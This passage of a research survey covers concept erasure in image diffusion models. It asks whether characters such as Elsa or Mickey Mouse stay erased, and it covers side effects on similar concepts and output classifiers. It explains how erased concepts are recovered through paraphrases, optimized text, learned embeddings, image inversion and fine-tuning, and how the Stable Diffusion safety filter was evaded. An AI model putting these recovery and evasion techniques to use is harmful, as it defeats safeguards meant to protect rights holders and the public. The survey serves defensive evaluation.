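Researchers developed these methods around Stable Diffusion, and some don't work on its successors. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that Unified Concept Editing works on any model with the right kind of cross-attention matrices. But newer rectified flow transformers such as FLUX have replaced cross-attention with a design that processes the words and the picture together. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes methods that rely on cross-attention as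 incompatible with these models.

Their own method looks only at the finished image. Earlier training methods correct the model's prediction at every step, which the researchers say changes the model more than necessary. They minimize

average over C_R of ‖F_θ(x_T, c) − F_θ′(x_T, ∅)‖² + β · average over C_N of ‖F_θ(x_T, c) − F_θ′(x_T, c)‖²

F_θ(x_T, c) is the finished image that the edited model makes from the starting noise x_T and the prompt c, and F_θ′(x_T, c) is the image that the original model makes from the same inputs. C_R is the set of prompts for concepts to remove, C_N is a set of neutral prompts, ∅ is a blank prompt, and β sets the weight given to preservation. The first half of the formula trains the model to treat "Batman" as a blank prompt, so nobody has to choose a replacement. The second half keeps the images for neutral prompts the same as before.

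The program learns which neurons to switch off, rather than adjusting the weights. It has to trace each neuron's effect back through every generation step, which would normally take a great deal of memory, so it stores only the result of each step and recalculates the rest when needed. Twenty training prompts were enough for an acceptable result.

The researchers tested five superheroes (Hulk, Superman, Wolverine, Captain America and Batman) on FLUX.1 [schnell], a fast model with 12 billion weights. A vision-language model judged whether the character still appeared in the pictures. In the table, FID measures how far the generated pictures are from a reference set, so lower is better. A higher prompt score means the pictures match their prompts better.

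| Method | Detection rate | FID | Prompt score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 40.4 | 0.31 |
| ESD | 81% | 46.9 | 0.21 |
| Concept Ablation | 11% | 96.5 | 0.19 |
| Minimalist Concept Erasure | 10% | 44.4 | 0.31 |

Concept Ablation removed the superheroes almost as well, but it badly damaged the model. ESD barely removed them, and *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Fast models such as this one learn to reproduce the effect of guidance in a single pass, so their prediction for "Batman" is already exaggerated. In the earlier example, the difference between the two predictions would be 0.8 instead of 0.2, and ESD would be training against a distorted version of the character's direction.

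A 10% detection rate is a good result, but the test covered only five superheroes and used ordinary prompts written by GPT-4o. The team tested hostile prompts only for nudity. The method did much worse on guns, knives and drugs, which the judge still detected 43% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the small size of these objects in the pictures. So if a prompt asked for Batman with a gun, the method would probably remove Batman more reliably than the gun.

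Switching off neurons may not remove a character for good. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) switched off the 14 neurons they had linked most strongly to dogs in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the model still drew dogs. They concluded that the information was spread across the network, much as Kowalczuk and colleagues had found for memorized images. Zhang and colleagues' method may work better because it selects neurons through training instead of in a single step.

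Other researchers have since adapted erasure to this type of model. For example, *FlowErase-RL* (2026) rewards the model for leaving the concept out, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts together.

Erasure for video is at an earlier stage. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) cites T2VUnlearning, a 2025 method for text-to-video diffusion models. *Compositional Concepts Erasing* (2026) cites FADE, a 2026 method for removing several concepts from video transformers. An edit that removes only SpongeBob's appearance could leave his walk and voice intact.

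### Erasing many characters

A studio is more likely to ask a developer to remove a whole series, or everything it owns, than a single character, and it will make more requests as new films appear. Edits made one after another can interfere with each other, a problem that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) tries to solve. Edits made at the same time can also interfere, because similar characters depend on some of the same weights.

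Liu, Zhang and Yuan (2025) point out in *DYME* that most prompts involve only one or two characters. If a model has erased every Disney character, the side effects of all those erasures appear in every picture, even when the user asked only for Mickey Mouse. Their method, DyME, trains a separate LoRA add-on for each character, which learns to draw scenes without that character. For each prompt, the system switches on only the LoRAs it needs and averages their predictions.

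Problems arise when two LoRAs run together and push the model in the same direction. To prevent this, training penalizes the overlap between them:

overlap(i, j) = ⟨ΔOᵢ, ΔOⱼ⟩ / (‖ΔOᵢ‖ · ‖ΔOⱼ‖)

ΔOᵢ is the change that LoRA i makes to the output of cross-attention, and ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies the matching numbers in two such changes and adds up the results. The overlap is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. A similar penalty applies to the LoRAs' weights, so that the separation also holds for prompts outside the training data. In tests on prompts that named two everyday things, at least one of them still appeared in 40% of pictures without the penalties and in 2% with both.

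Liu and colleagues combine success at erasing and success at preserving into one score:

score = 2 / [1/(1 − e) + 1/u]

Here e is the share of pictures that still show an erased concept, and u is the share of pictures in which other concepts survive. A method scores low if it fails to erase the concept or damages the others. When the list of concepts to erase grew to 20, ESD, Concept Ablation and one other method fell to around 30%. DyME stayed at about 91%, partly because it is designed to leave the LoRAs for the other 19 concepts switched off.

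The tests most like what a studio would request use a new benchmark of about 300 characters, grouped by series and brand. The system must remove every character in a group at once.

| Size of group | Series: still detected | Brand: still detected |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Medium | 8.0% | 24.5% |
| Large | 17.5% | 51.0% |

So DyME works well for a small series and fails about half the time for a large brand. MACE left only 4.5% for large brands, but it also did more damage to everything else. (Even the unedited model did poorly on the preservation test for large brands, so those scores don't say much about how much damage the methods do.)

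DyME gives up two advantages of ordinary erasure. Somebody has to tell the system which characters a prompt involves, so an indirect prompt such as "videogame, plumber" raises the same detection problem as it does for prompt filters. The LoRAs are also separate from the main model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave them out. DyME therefore suits a hosted service better than a model with downloadable weights.

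### How erasure differs from unlearning

Researchers often use "erasure" and "unlearning" interchangeably, but erasure is only meant to stop a model from producing a concept, while full unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

This makes erasing characters much more practical, because nobody has to find every picture of an Elsa backpack in the training data to run ESD. Mansi and colleagues list 150,000 hours of computing for retraining a model and 2.5 hours for ESD.

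Retraining a model on filtered data doesn't guarantee that it will stop producing unwanted content either. While testing ESD, Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0.

But erasure is a weaker standard, because Kumari and colleagues' objective covers only what the model draws when a prompt names the target. A model could meet it perfectly and still hold Elsa's whole design in its weights, just as Kowalczuk and colleagues found that single memorized images remained after pruning. An edit that reliably prevents pictures of Elsa stabbing people may be enough if those pictures are Disney's complaint, but erasure can't resolve an objection to the model having learned from Disney's films at all.

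### Can a developer erase only the combination?

All of these methods remove Elsa from birthday cards too, which is no use to an owner who licenses her for them.

Nie and colleagues designed their method, CoGFD, to erase only the combination. For any prompt, let D be the distance between the edited model's noise predictions and the original's, added up over the early, noisy steps in which combinations take shape. For a combination m made of the concepts c₁ to cₖ, training minimizes

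L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ))

where exp is the exponential function and α, between 0 and 1, balances the two halves. The first half gets smaller as the model's behavior on "Elsa stabs a man" moves away from the original. The second half gets larger if its behavior on "Elsa" or "a man being stabbed" changes, so training has to break the combination while leaving its parts alone.

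To cover other wordings of the same scene, a language model suggests equivalent and narrower versions and breaks each into its parts. A second language model checks the suggestions. When Nie and colleagues left out the breakdown into parts, the single concepts' scores for matching the prompt fell from 29.8 to 25.0.

The team also erased pairs of an object and a painting style, such as a cat drawn as a sketch, then checked whether the model could still draw the same objects in other pictures. The unedited model drew the right object 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% after CoGFD and 47.5% after ESD. ESD had removed the pairs largely by removing the objects themselves.

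Mansi and colleagues' method, TRuST, changes fewer weights. It makes a picture from the unwanted prompt, scores how well the picture matches the prompt, and works out how strongly each cross-attention weight affects that score. It then adjusts only the weights whose effect is more than two standard deviations above the average. The most important weights change as training proceeds, so the program selects them again after every step. For combinations, the objective is

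L = β · log |∂ε_θ(z, c)/∂θ| + average of ‖ε_θ(z, p) − ε‖²

The first part measures how sensitive the prediction for the unwanted prompt c is to the weights θ, and β sets how much this part counts. Reducing this sensitivity weakens the weights' influence on the unwanted scene. The second part is the ordinary training error for prompts p that the model should keep handling well, where ε is the noise the program added.

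TRuST needed 60 steps and about 15 minutes, less than half the steps CoGFD took. Mansi and colleagues then erased four combinations together: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving, a child drinking alcohol and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol. The unedited model scored 31.3 for how well its images matched their prompts. After the erasure, the score was 21.1 for the four unwanted scenes and 30.7 for other prompts.

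So developers can erase a combination and largely keep its parts, at least in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The main tests used ordinary people and objects, though, and protecting famous characters could require many more edits. Fifty characters and ten kinds of harmful context make 500 combinations, not counting the different ways to depict each kind of harm. TRuST has handled four combinations. A general rule such as "no copyrighted character with blood" probably wouldn't help, because He and colleagues found that "copyrighted character" was useless as a negative prompt. Adding more edits also has a drawback, since *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found that aggressive erasure often makes models worse at combining concepts in harmless prompts.

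Paired examples might make erasure easier. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) trains a model on matched unsafe and safe versions of the same content, so that it learns to replace the unsafe part and keep the rest. For a licensed character, the pairs could show Elsa with a bloody knife and Elsa in the same pose with a snowball. If this worked, the model would generalize from the pairs to other violent images of Elsa, and the developer wouldn't have to list every weapon. The method would still need testing on characters.

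A model that can no longer draw only the combination of Elsa and a stabbing can still, by design, draw each separately. Licensees want this, but it may also make the combination easier to restore than a character the model can no longer draw at all.

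## Does an erased character stay erased, and what else is lost?

Erasure can remove Elsa's design from a model's weights, or it can just cut the link between the design and her name. A user who types "Elsa" can't tell which has happened. The difference appears when someone tries to generate the design without using her name.

Researchers test whether a character stays erased by giving the model inputs other than the character's name. Some tests use only paraphrases that any user could type. Others use text that a program has optimized to bring the character back, embeddings that don't correspond to any words, or an existing picture. The most thorough tests train the model further, which requires access to its weights.

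### Ordinary paraphrases

Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 erasure methods on 18 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, including Pikachu, Iron Man and Homer Simpson. Their benchmark, EraseEval, uses some prompts that name the concept and others that only hint at it. For the hints, the score is

M₂ = λ · cos(a, b)

Here a and b are embeddings of the pictures that the original and erased models make from the same prompt, and cos measures how similar they are. The factor λ is 0 if the judges still find the character in the erased model's picture and 1 if they don't. A high score means the character is gone and the rest of the picture is much the same. The score for prompts with names works similarly but compares written descriptions of the two pictures.

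Every method scored at least 0.92 when the prompts named one of the three characters. Scores varied much more when the prompts used hints instead, as these five methods show.

| Method | Pikachu | Iron Man | Homer Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| ESD | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| MACE | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Receler | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

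Receler trains small add-ons to resist hostile prompts. A score of zero means the judges found Pikachu in every picture. Concept Ablation therefore removed Pikachu completely when people typed his name, but not at all when they described him. A score of 0.6 is harder to interpret, because removing a character also changes the picture, which lowers the similarity.

Homer Simpson seems to have stayed erased much better than Pikachu, but the prompts may explain part of the difference. Fuchi and Takagi note that prompts that hint at copyrighted content often produce varied images that don't reproduce the target accurately. They also generated only five images per prompt, so small differences in the table mean little.

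A larger benchmark, *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), produced similar results. It tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, using names, nicknames, and short and long descriptions. Most methods did noticeably worse on the descriptions. For example, a model that no longer drew a dog on request drew one for "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". People could usually identify the concepts from the descriptions. The supplement reports that four native English speakers, choosing from five options, identified the right concept for 91% of a sample of short descriptions and 93% of long ones.

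### Optimized text and learned embeddings

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three erasure methods with a wider range of inputs. They erased ten everyday things, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then used a detector to check whether each one still appeared in the pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which it did. Without erasure, prompts that named one of these things produced it 96.1% of the time.

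| What the tester supplies | ESD | Unified Concept Editing | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt with the object's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Optimized text | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| An embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| An embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Starting noise derived from a picture, using the original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
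| Starting noise derived from a picture, using the erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's training against hostile prompts clearly helped with optimized text. It helped less with embeddings learned on the erased model, which brought the objects back more than half the time.

How well learned embeddings work depends heavily on access to the erased model's weights, but withholding those weights isn't a complete defense. A variation on the test that used only the original model still raised the rate from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for Unified Concept Editing. Developers who erase a character from an already public model should expect people to have the original.

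*SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) provides the best evidence on characters. The researchers used seven methods to erase Mickey Mouse, R2-D2 and Grumpy Cat, one at a time. When prompts named the characters, no method left any of them in more than 12% of pictures. The researchers then tried to bring the characters back with optimized text and learned embeddings, using a vision-language model to check whether they had returned. They also measured image quality by FID, where lower is better, on 5,000 pictures generated from everyday captions. The results for Mickey Mouse in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are below.

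| Method | Returned with optimized text | Returned with a learned embedding | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 94% | 97% | 17.0 |
| Concept Ablation | 89% | 96% | 18.7 |
| MACE | 93% | 95% | 17.0 |
| DUO | 89% | 93% | 18.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 3% | 97% | 18.7 |
| RACE | 7% | 97% | 24.4 |
| STEREO | 8% | 1% | 27.3 |
| SuMa | 19% | 19% | 22.5 |

Concept Ablation and MACE kept image quality close to the original but did little to stop a tester who could use inputs other than ordinary words. AdvUnlearn and RACE, which train against optimized text, resist it well but failed completely against learned embeddings. STEREO stopped both kinds of attack but greatly reduced image quality. SuMa, the researchers' own method, falls between these extremes.

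### Why Mickey Mouse comes back

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to get a model to produce a character. They used Concept Ablation to erase a learned embedding for a concept, and similar embeddings stopped producing it too. But a new search on the modified model found another embedding that worked. Its cosine similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

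The researchers repeatedly searched and erased, collecting the embeddings they found. When they used STEREO to erase the first two embeddings together, new searches still brought the concepts back 85% of the time. Erasing the first three together cut this to 3%. They conclude that a character occupies a subspace, a region spanned by several embeddings, and that a robust erasure has to cover all of it.

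SuMa does this by moving the character's region onto a nearby harmless one. To find a suitable replacement concept, it looks at the early steps of each search, when an embedding that will eventually mean R2-D2 still means something like "robot". If P is the matrix that projects onto the region spanned by these early embeddings, training shrinks

Σ ‖W u − P W u‖²

where each u is an embedding that produces the character and W is a cross-attention matrix. The difference inside the bars is the part of the output that lies outside the harmless region. SuMa adds Concept Ablation's training loss to this. The addition matters, because learned embeddings brought Mickey Mouse back 43% of the time without it and 19% with it.

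The choice of replacement largely determines the balance between robustness and quality. The researchers normally took their early embedding from step 50 of the search, which gave an FID of 22.3 and let the three characters come back in 17% of pictures on average. When they took it from step 70, where it already resembled the character, FID improved to 17.7, but the characters came back 83% of the time. Replacing Mickey Mouse with a lookalike requires little change to the model, which helps preserve quality but also leaves much of him in place.

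Nguyen and colleagues count an erasure as robust if the concept returns in fewer than 20% of pictures. That is lenient for a character in a harmful context, since someone who can make ten pictures in a minute will probably get one that shows the character. Even so, SuMa barely passes with Mickey Mouse, and optimized text brought Grumpy Cat back in exactly 20% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

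Also, even when a search brings back an erased character, the model may not have stored the character's whole design. Learned embeddings were originally used to personalize models with new objects, so a search might assemble a rough Mickey Mouse from round ears, red shorts and white gloves. Kowalczuk and colleagues' search recovered almost none of the images that their model hadn't memorized, which is some evidence that recovery depends on what the model stored. A similar control for characters would run the search on a model trained without images of Mickey Mouse.

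### Starting from a picture, and training further

The last two rows of the table from *M-ErasureBench* test a technique from image editing. A program runs the generation process backward to find the starting noise for an existing picture, and the model then generates from that noise. When the tester had the erased model and used a blank prompt, this brought back the erased object more than 92% of the time for all three erasure methods.

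These high rates are weaker evidence that erasure failed than they seem, because the tester supplied a picture of the object. The model may be reconstructing that picture more than using what it learned about airplanes. The rates still matter for harmful contexts, because somebody who wants to put a knife in Elsa's hand can start from a film still, and then it makes little difference whether the model can draw her without one.

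Weng and colleagues also found that the erased object reappeared more often with a blank prompt than with one that named it. This fits the idea that erasure mostly acts through the words in the prompt. If the edit had removed the model's ability to depict the object, leaving out the name shouldn't have made the object so much more likely to return.

A proposed partial remedy, IRECE, uses attention maps partway through generation to find the part of the picture associated with the erased concept, then replaces that part with fresh noise. In the hardest test, this cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for Unified Concept Editing. IRECE must be told which concept to look for, and users of a downloaded copy of the model could leave it out.

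It is even harder to make an erasure withstand further training. Weng and colleagues report that Naveen George and colleagues revived erased concepts by training models on a few examples. No erasure could prevent this entirely, and neither could filtering the training data. At best, a model would relearn Elsa as slowly as it would learn a new character, but after a poor erasure it would relearn her faster.

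### How much of this evidence concerns characters?

Research on concept erasure has seldom tested copyrighted characters. *EMMA*, by Wei and colleagues, lists the concepts tested in 19 earlier papers on erasure methods and benchmarks. Fifteen tested nudity or other unsafe content, and only four tested copyrighted material, a category that isn't limited to characters. In *EMMA*'s own tests, it consists of 30 brand logos, including Marvel and Barbie but not Spider-Man.

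This is partly because researchers studying unsafe content can use a ready-made set of prompts and an existing nudity detector. Nguyen and colleagues had no such detector for their three characters, so they had to use a general vision-language model. Together, EraseEval and *SuMa* cover five fictional characters and Grumpy Cat, a real animal. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are several generations old.

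Erasure methods that block a name often fail against descriptions and learned embeddings, whether the target is a truck, a painter's style or Mickey Mouse. The same is probably true of other characters, such as Elsa. Newer models might behave differently, but they need to be tested before anyone assumes they are safer.

Neither the actual rates nor the ranking of methods carries over from nudity to characters, so a method that works well on nudity may protect a character poorly. The clearest example is DUO, which trains a model on pairs of pictures, one with the unwanted content and one with that content edited out. After DUO erased nudity, learned embeddings brought it back only 7% of the time, compared with 93% for Mickey Mouse. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because "naked" and "dressed" are clearly different, while Grumpy Cat and an ordinary cat are not. When they tried turning Grumpy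 Cat into a dog instead, other cats became dogs too.

SuMa has the opposite problem and works poorly on nudity. Its early embeddings for "nudity" already represent nudity, so they don't supply a harmless replacement.

None of these robustness tests covered fictional characters in harmful scenes, or models from which only a combination, such as Elsa and a stabbing, had been erased.

### What happens to similar characters?

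An erasure can also remove too much. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench to measure this. It covers more than 100 concepts, with at least ten prompts for each and ten pictures per prompt. After erasing a concept such as "cat" from Stable Diffusion, the researchers checked whether the model still drew cats, whether it drew them for synonyms such as "kitten", and whether it could still draw similar animals such as tigers. The table shows how often a classifier recognized the requested object in each of these three tests, averaged over ten erased objects.

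| Method | Erased object (lower is better) | Synonyms (lower is better) | Similar objects (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% |

Unified Concept Editing did the least damage to the model's ability to draw similar objects, but it also erased the least. Every other method reduced that ability by roughly a fifth.

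The damage can be worse when the concepts are more closely related. After Receler erased one narrow category, such as goldfish, requests for similar ones, such as guppies or koi, succeeded only 36.7% of the time, down from 92.1%. Erasing a concept also affects others that usually appear with it. In tests such as erasing "sun" and asking for "moon", the success rate fell from 88.5% to between 57.5% and 86.1%, depending on the method. Luigi looks like Mario and often appears with him, so erasing Mario would probably damage Luigi too. That wouldn't matter if Nintendo wanted both removed, but it would be a real problem for a developer with a license for only one of them.

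The remaining pictures of similar concepts were often lower in quality, too. After the researchers erased "cat", an automatic score for freedom from visible flaws fell from 87.7 to between 72.4 and 74.6 for similar animals. Typical flaws included misplaced body parts and blurriness. Eleven people from the researchers' institution compared pictures of similar concepts from the original model and from models edited with Unified Concept Editing. They mostly preferred the original model's pictures, even though Unified Concept Editing was the gentlest method in the table.

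These figures may be somewhat pessimistic. For methods that need a replacement concept, Amara and colleagues normally used an empty prompt, which a careful developer wouldn't do. They tried real replacements in two cases and saw no consistent improvement, but one of those replacements was "internet meme" for Grumpy Cat, which is a strange substitute for a cat.

Fuchi and Takagi, however, found minimal effects on other concepts for every method except SDD, which largely ruined the model. The two teams got different results because they prompted the models for different things. Fuchi and Takagi used a general collection of everyday captions, few of which involve anything close to Pikachu. A model can easily pass that test even if it can no longer draw other small yellow creatures.

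EraseEval does at least stop a method from hiding a serious failure behind good results elsewhere. It combines two scores for erasure with two for preservation:

M = (M₁ · M₂ · M₃ · M₄)^(1/4)

M₁ covers prompts with names, M₂ covers prompts with hints, M₃ measures how well other pictures still match their captions, and M₄ measures the quality of those pictures. If any score is zero, the total is zero. SDD scored 0.94 for removing copyrighted content by name but zero for image quality, so its total was zero.

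### Subclasses that survive and details that move

In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) studied how erasing one concept affects others in a hierarchy. They organized 79 everyday objects into 11 broad classes, such as "vehicle" and "furniture", and described each object with combinations of size, color and material, which gave 5,056 prompts. They tested six methods and generated four images per prompt with each edited model.

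Erasing a broad class had almost no effect on its members. After an edit to remove "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles 92 to 95% of the time, compared with 96% before. Erasing "Disney princesses" might therefore leave a model still able to generate Elsa. A developer would probably need to list every princess, and perhaps every form she appears in.

Erasing a single object worked better, but about a quarter to a third of prompts for the object and its variants still produced it. Models that no longer drew "a bird" still drew "a red bird". Success on things the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 92% to between 53% and 68%, with the largest drops for things closest to the erased object. After an edit to remove "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair with any of the methods shown.

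The researchers also found that an erased object's details can move to something else in the picture. After erasing an object, they prompted the models for it and a second object, such as a wooden bench and a bird. Some edited models drew a wooden bird. The unedited model misplaced the detail in about 36% of pictures, compared with 52 to 62% for the edited models.

If a user asks for "a blood-covered Elsa and a snowman", a model with Elsa erased might draw a blood-covered snowman. If the snowman looks like Olaf, the image still shows a Disney character covered in blood. Nobody has tested this with an erased character and a harmful detail.

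Wei and colleagues confirmed that most methods harm similar concepts more than random ones. They also measured effects that other benchmarks omit. Several methods shifted pictures of unspecified people, to varying degrees, toward men and toward white people. Generation took two to eight times as long after erasure, though the supplement to *EMMA* attributes the slowdown mainly to how researchers wrote the code. Most of the edited models needed no more computation per picture than the original, so better software should remove much of the delay.

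In the supplement, the team checked three automatic judges against human labels, and all three were much less accurate on pictures from erased models. The best one scored 0.97 on the original model's pictures but 0.68 on those from erased models. Erasure tends to produce odd, half-recognizable objects that are hard to classify. Differences of a few percentage points between methods in this line of research therefore deserve little trust, although the gap between 1% and 97% for Mickey Mouse is far too large to be explained by judge error.

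### Can a developer protect the neighbors?

One approach is to give the erasure method a list of things to preserve. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat", they added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list. Those animals came out better, though still worse than before the erasure. But as the list grew, cats began to reappear. If a developer erasing Elsa lists similar princesses to preserve, each addition could likewise bring back some of Elsa.

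Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a more elaborate remedy. Their method, NLCE, finds neighbors automatically by searching a large list, such as the titles of Wikipedia articles, for concrete and reasonably popular things that resemble the target. It then modifies cross-attention with the matrix

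P = I − β P_F + γ P_N P_F

Here I is the identity matrix, P_F picks out the directions associated with the target, and P_N picks out those of its neighbors. β and γ, both between 0 and 1, set the strength of removal and repair, respectively. The second term removes the target's directions, and the third restores any part of them shared with the neighbors.

In a toy version with two numbers per concept, Elsa is (1, 0), Anna is (0.6, 0.8), and β and γ are both 1. Removal alone turns Anna into (0, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.80 to the original. Adding the repair term makes her (0.22, 1.09) and raises the similarity to 0.90. But Elsa becomes (0.36, 0.48), which points in exactly the same direction as Anna. A prompt for Elsa would therefore tend to produce a weaker version of Anna, another character owned by the same company.

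As the picture forms, NLCE then uses attention maps to find regions where traces of the target remain. It weakens the target's influence there and sets the network's internal values to zero in the worst spots. The rest of the picture should stay the same.

In tests on dog breeds, NLCE removed the Bluetick hound completely and kept 75.9% of the model's ability to draw other breeds, compared with 45.6% for MACE and 56.7% for Unified Concept Editing. The most relevant test for characters used prompts for two celebrities in one picture, one to remove and one to keep. The unwanted celebrity appeared in at most 1.3% of pictures, and the other appeared in 93 to 97%. GLoCE, an older localized method, did about equally well on celebrities but often failed to remove dog breeds.

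Shi and colleagues don't report results for fictional characters, but celebrities are a fairly good stand-in, since both are specific figures with recognizable faces. The tests described here use names, so they can't show whether NLCE would stop descriptions or learned embeddings from producing an erased figure.

### From one character to hundreds

A studio has many characters to erase, and they often look alike. Shi and colleagues show how erasing many similar concepts together can affect a model, using ten dog breeds as the test case.

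| Method | Erased breeds still drawn | Other breeds still drawn |
|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| ESD (cross-attention version) | 24.8% | 35.6% |
| GLoCE | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| NLCE | 26.8% | 91.9% |

MACE removed the ten breeds almost perfectly, but it also removed practically every other breed. When it erased only one breed, it kept 43 to 46% of the others. The results for ten flowers were similar.

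NLCE's 91.9% is impressive, but the comparison favors it. It checks which erased concepts are relevant to each prompt and applies only those edits, as DyME does with its LoRAs. That probably explains why it preserved other breeds better with ten erasures than with one. However, the erased breeds still appeared in more than a quarter of pictures, and like DyME, NLCE could miss a character the prompt doesn't name.

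The damage from erasing concepts depends on how similar they are as well as how many there are. A model edited with Unified Concept Editing kept its image quality after 100 artists were erased, but erasing ten dog breeds ruined most of its other dogs. Dog breeds share nearly all their features, so the ten edits all change the same ones. Erasing Elsa, Pikachu and Darth Vader should therefore do less harm per character than erasing ten Disney princesses.

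Grouping can help if the items are versions of the same thing. Amara and colleagues found fewer visible flaws in similar concepts when they erased an object together with its synonyms than when they erased it alone. Adding unrelated concepts did not have this benefit. Saha and colleagues erased up to 63 variants of an object, such as "red couch" and "large couch", and found that erasing them one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once. When all 63 were erased together, the models still drew couches. Erasing one at a time may not help with different characters, because their edits can undo one another, but it seems a sensible way to handle Elsa in her various costumes.

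Even less is known about whether erasure lasts when many characters are erased. Nguyen and colleagues erased several concepts together and report that SuMa still resisted attempts to recover them with learned embeddings, but they studied only ten concepts. SuMa takes about 23 minutes per concept, so 300 characters would need about 115 hours if the time grew in proportion, which a large developer could easily manage. Image quality is the likely obstacle, since erasing Mickey Mouse alone raised FID (lower is better) from 17.0 to 22.5.

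Even with an excellent method that worked on 95% of characters, users could still bring back 15 characters from a list of 300. People who share harmful pictures would soon learn which ones.

### Is it enough to stop ordinary users?

A developer could reply that these tests are too strict. Hardly anyone who wants a picture of Elsa will search for embeddings, and if there are other safeguards, erasure only has to stop ordinary users.

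Users of a hosted service can't insert embeddings or retrain the model unless the service lets them, so the highest return rates, such as Mickey Mouse's 97%, mostly don't apply. But ordinary users describe characters, and a model edited with Concept Ablation still produced Pikachu whenever a prompt described it. Many services also accept uploaded pictures, which give the model the design that the erasure was meant to remove.

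The other safeguards then have to catch much of what erasure misses. Suppose that 20% of descriptions still produce the character after erasure, and that a check on the finished image misses 10% of characters. If the two kinds of failure were independent, only 2% of descriptions would get past both safeguards. They may well not be, because a slightly altered Elsa could both survive erasure and be harder for a classifier to recognize.

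A hosted service also has less need to accept the damage, because it can steer away from Elsa on just the requests that seem to be for her. Erasure still has some value as a backup for requests the service misses. Whether that justifies worse depictions of Anna depends on how good the service's other checks are.

The reply doesn't hold for a downloadable model, because users can remove any safeguards that back up the erasure, and they have all the access that the harder tests assume. Erasure would still stop people who type "Elsa" and then give up, and they may be the majority. But the others don't all need technical skill, because one person can learn an embedding or train a LoRA and share the small file for everyone else to download.

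So a developer who plans to release weights shouldn't rely on a test that prompts the model with characters' names. A more useful test would compare how much further training it takes to bring Elsa back with how much it takes to teach her to a similar model that was never trained on her. If bringing her back takes much less training, the erasure mostly hid her rather than removing her.

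## Can a classifier catch the finished image?

An output classifier inspects the image after the model has made it, so it can work whether the user typed "Elsa", described an ice queen or used a learned embedding. It can also catch output that is more harmful than the request. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who asks for "a video of a civil conflict" and gets extreme gore.

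The simplest way to check a finished image is to compare it with a short list of stored concepts. Developers can also compare it with reference pictures or query a vision-language model about it.

### Comparing the picture with stored concepts

Stable Diffusion came with an early version of this check. Its developers didn't document it, so *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022) worked out the design from the public code. The checker stores CLIP embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts. It computes the finished picture's own embedding, e(x), and discards the picture if, for any stored concept cᵢ,

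cos(e(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ

Here cos is cosine similarity and τᵢ is the threshold for that concept. If the threshold is 0.20, the classifier blocks a picture that scores 0.21 and allows one that scores 0.19. Lowering the threshold to 0.18 would block the second picture too, along with any harmless ones that score the same.

This check takes very little computation, but it covers only the concepts on its list. Hoag and colleagues note that earlier researchers easily got around it by adding extra details to prompts, and that the check didn't restrict pictures of politicians. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a similar weakness in filters that compare prompts with concepts, where small changes in wording can push a score just under the threshold.

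The old checker also stores some "special care" concepts, and if a picture resembles one of these, it lowers the thresholds for the 17 concepts on its main list. A developer could use this feature for characters by making Elsa a special care concept and adding violence to the main list. Elsa with a birthday cake would still pass, but the checker would flag a picture of her at a lower level of violence than a picture of a stranger.

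### Matching the picture against a library

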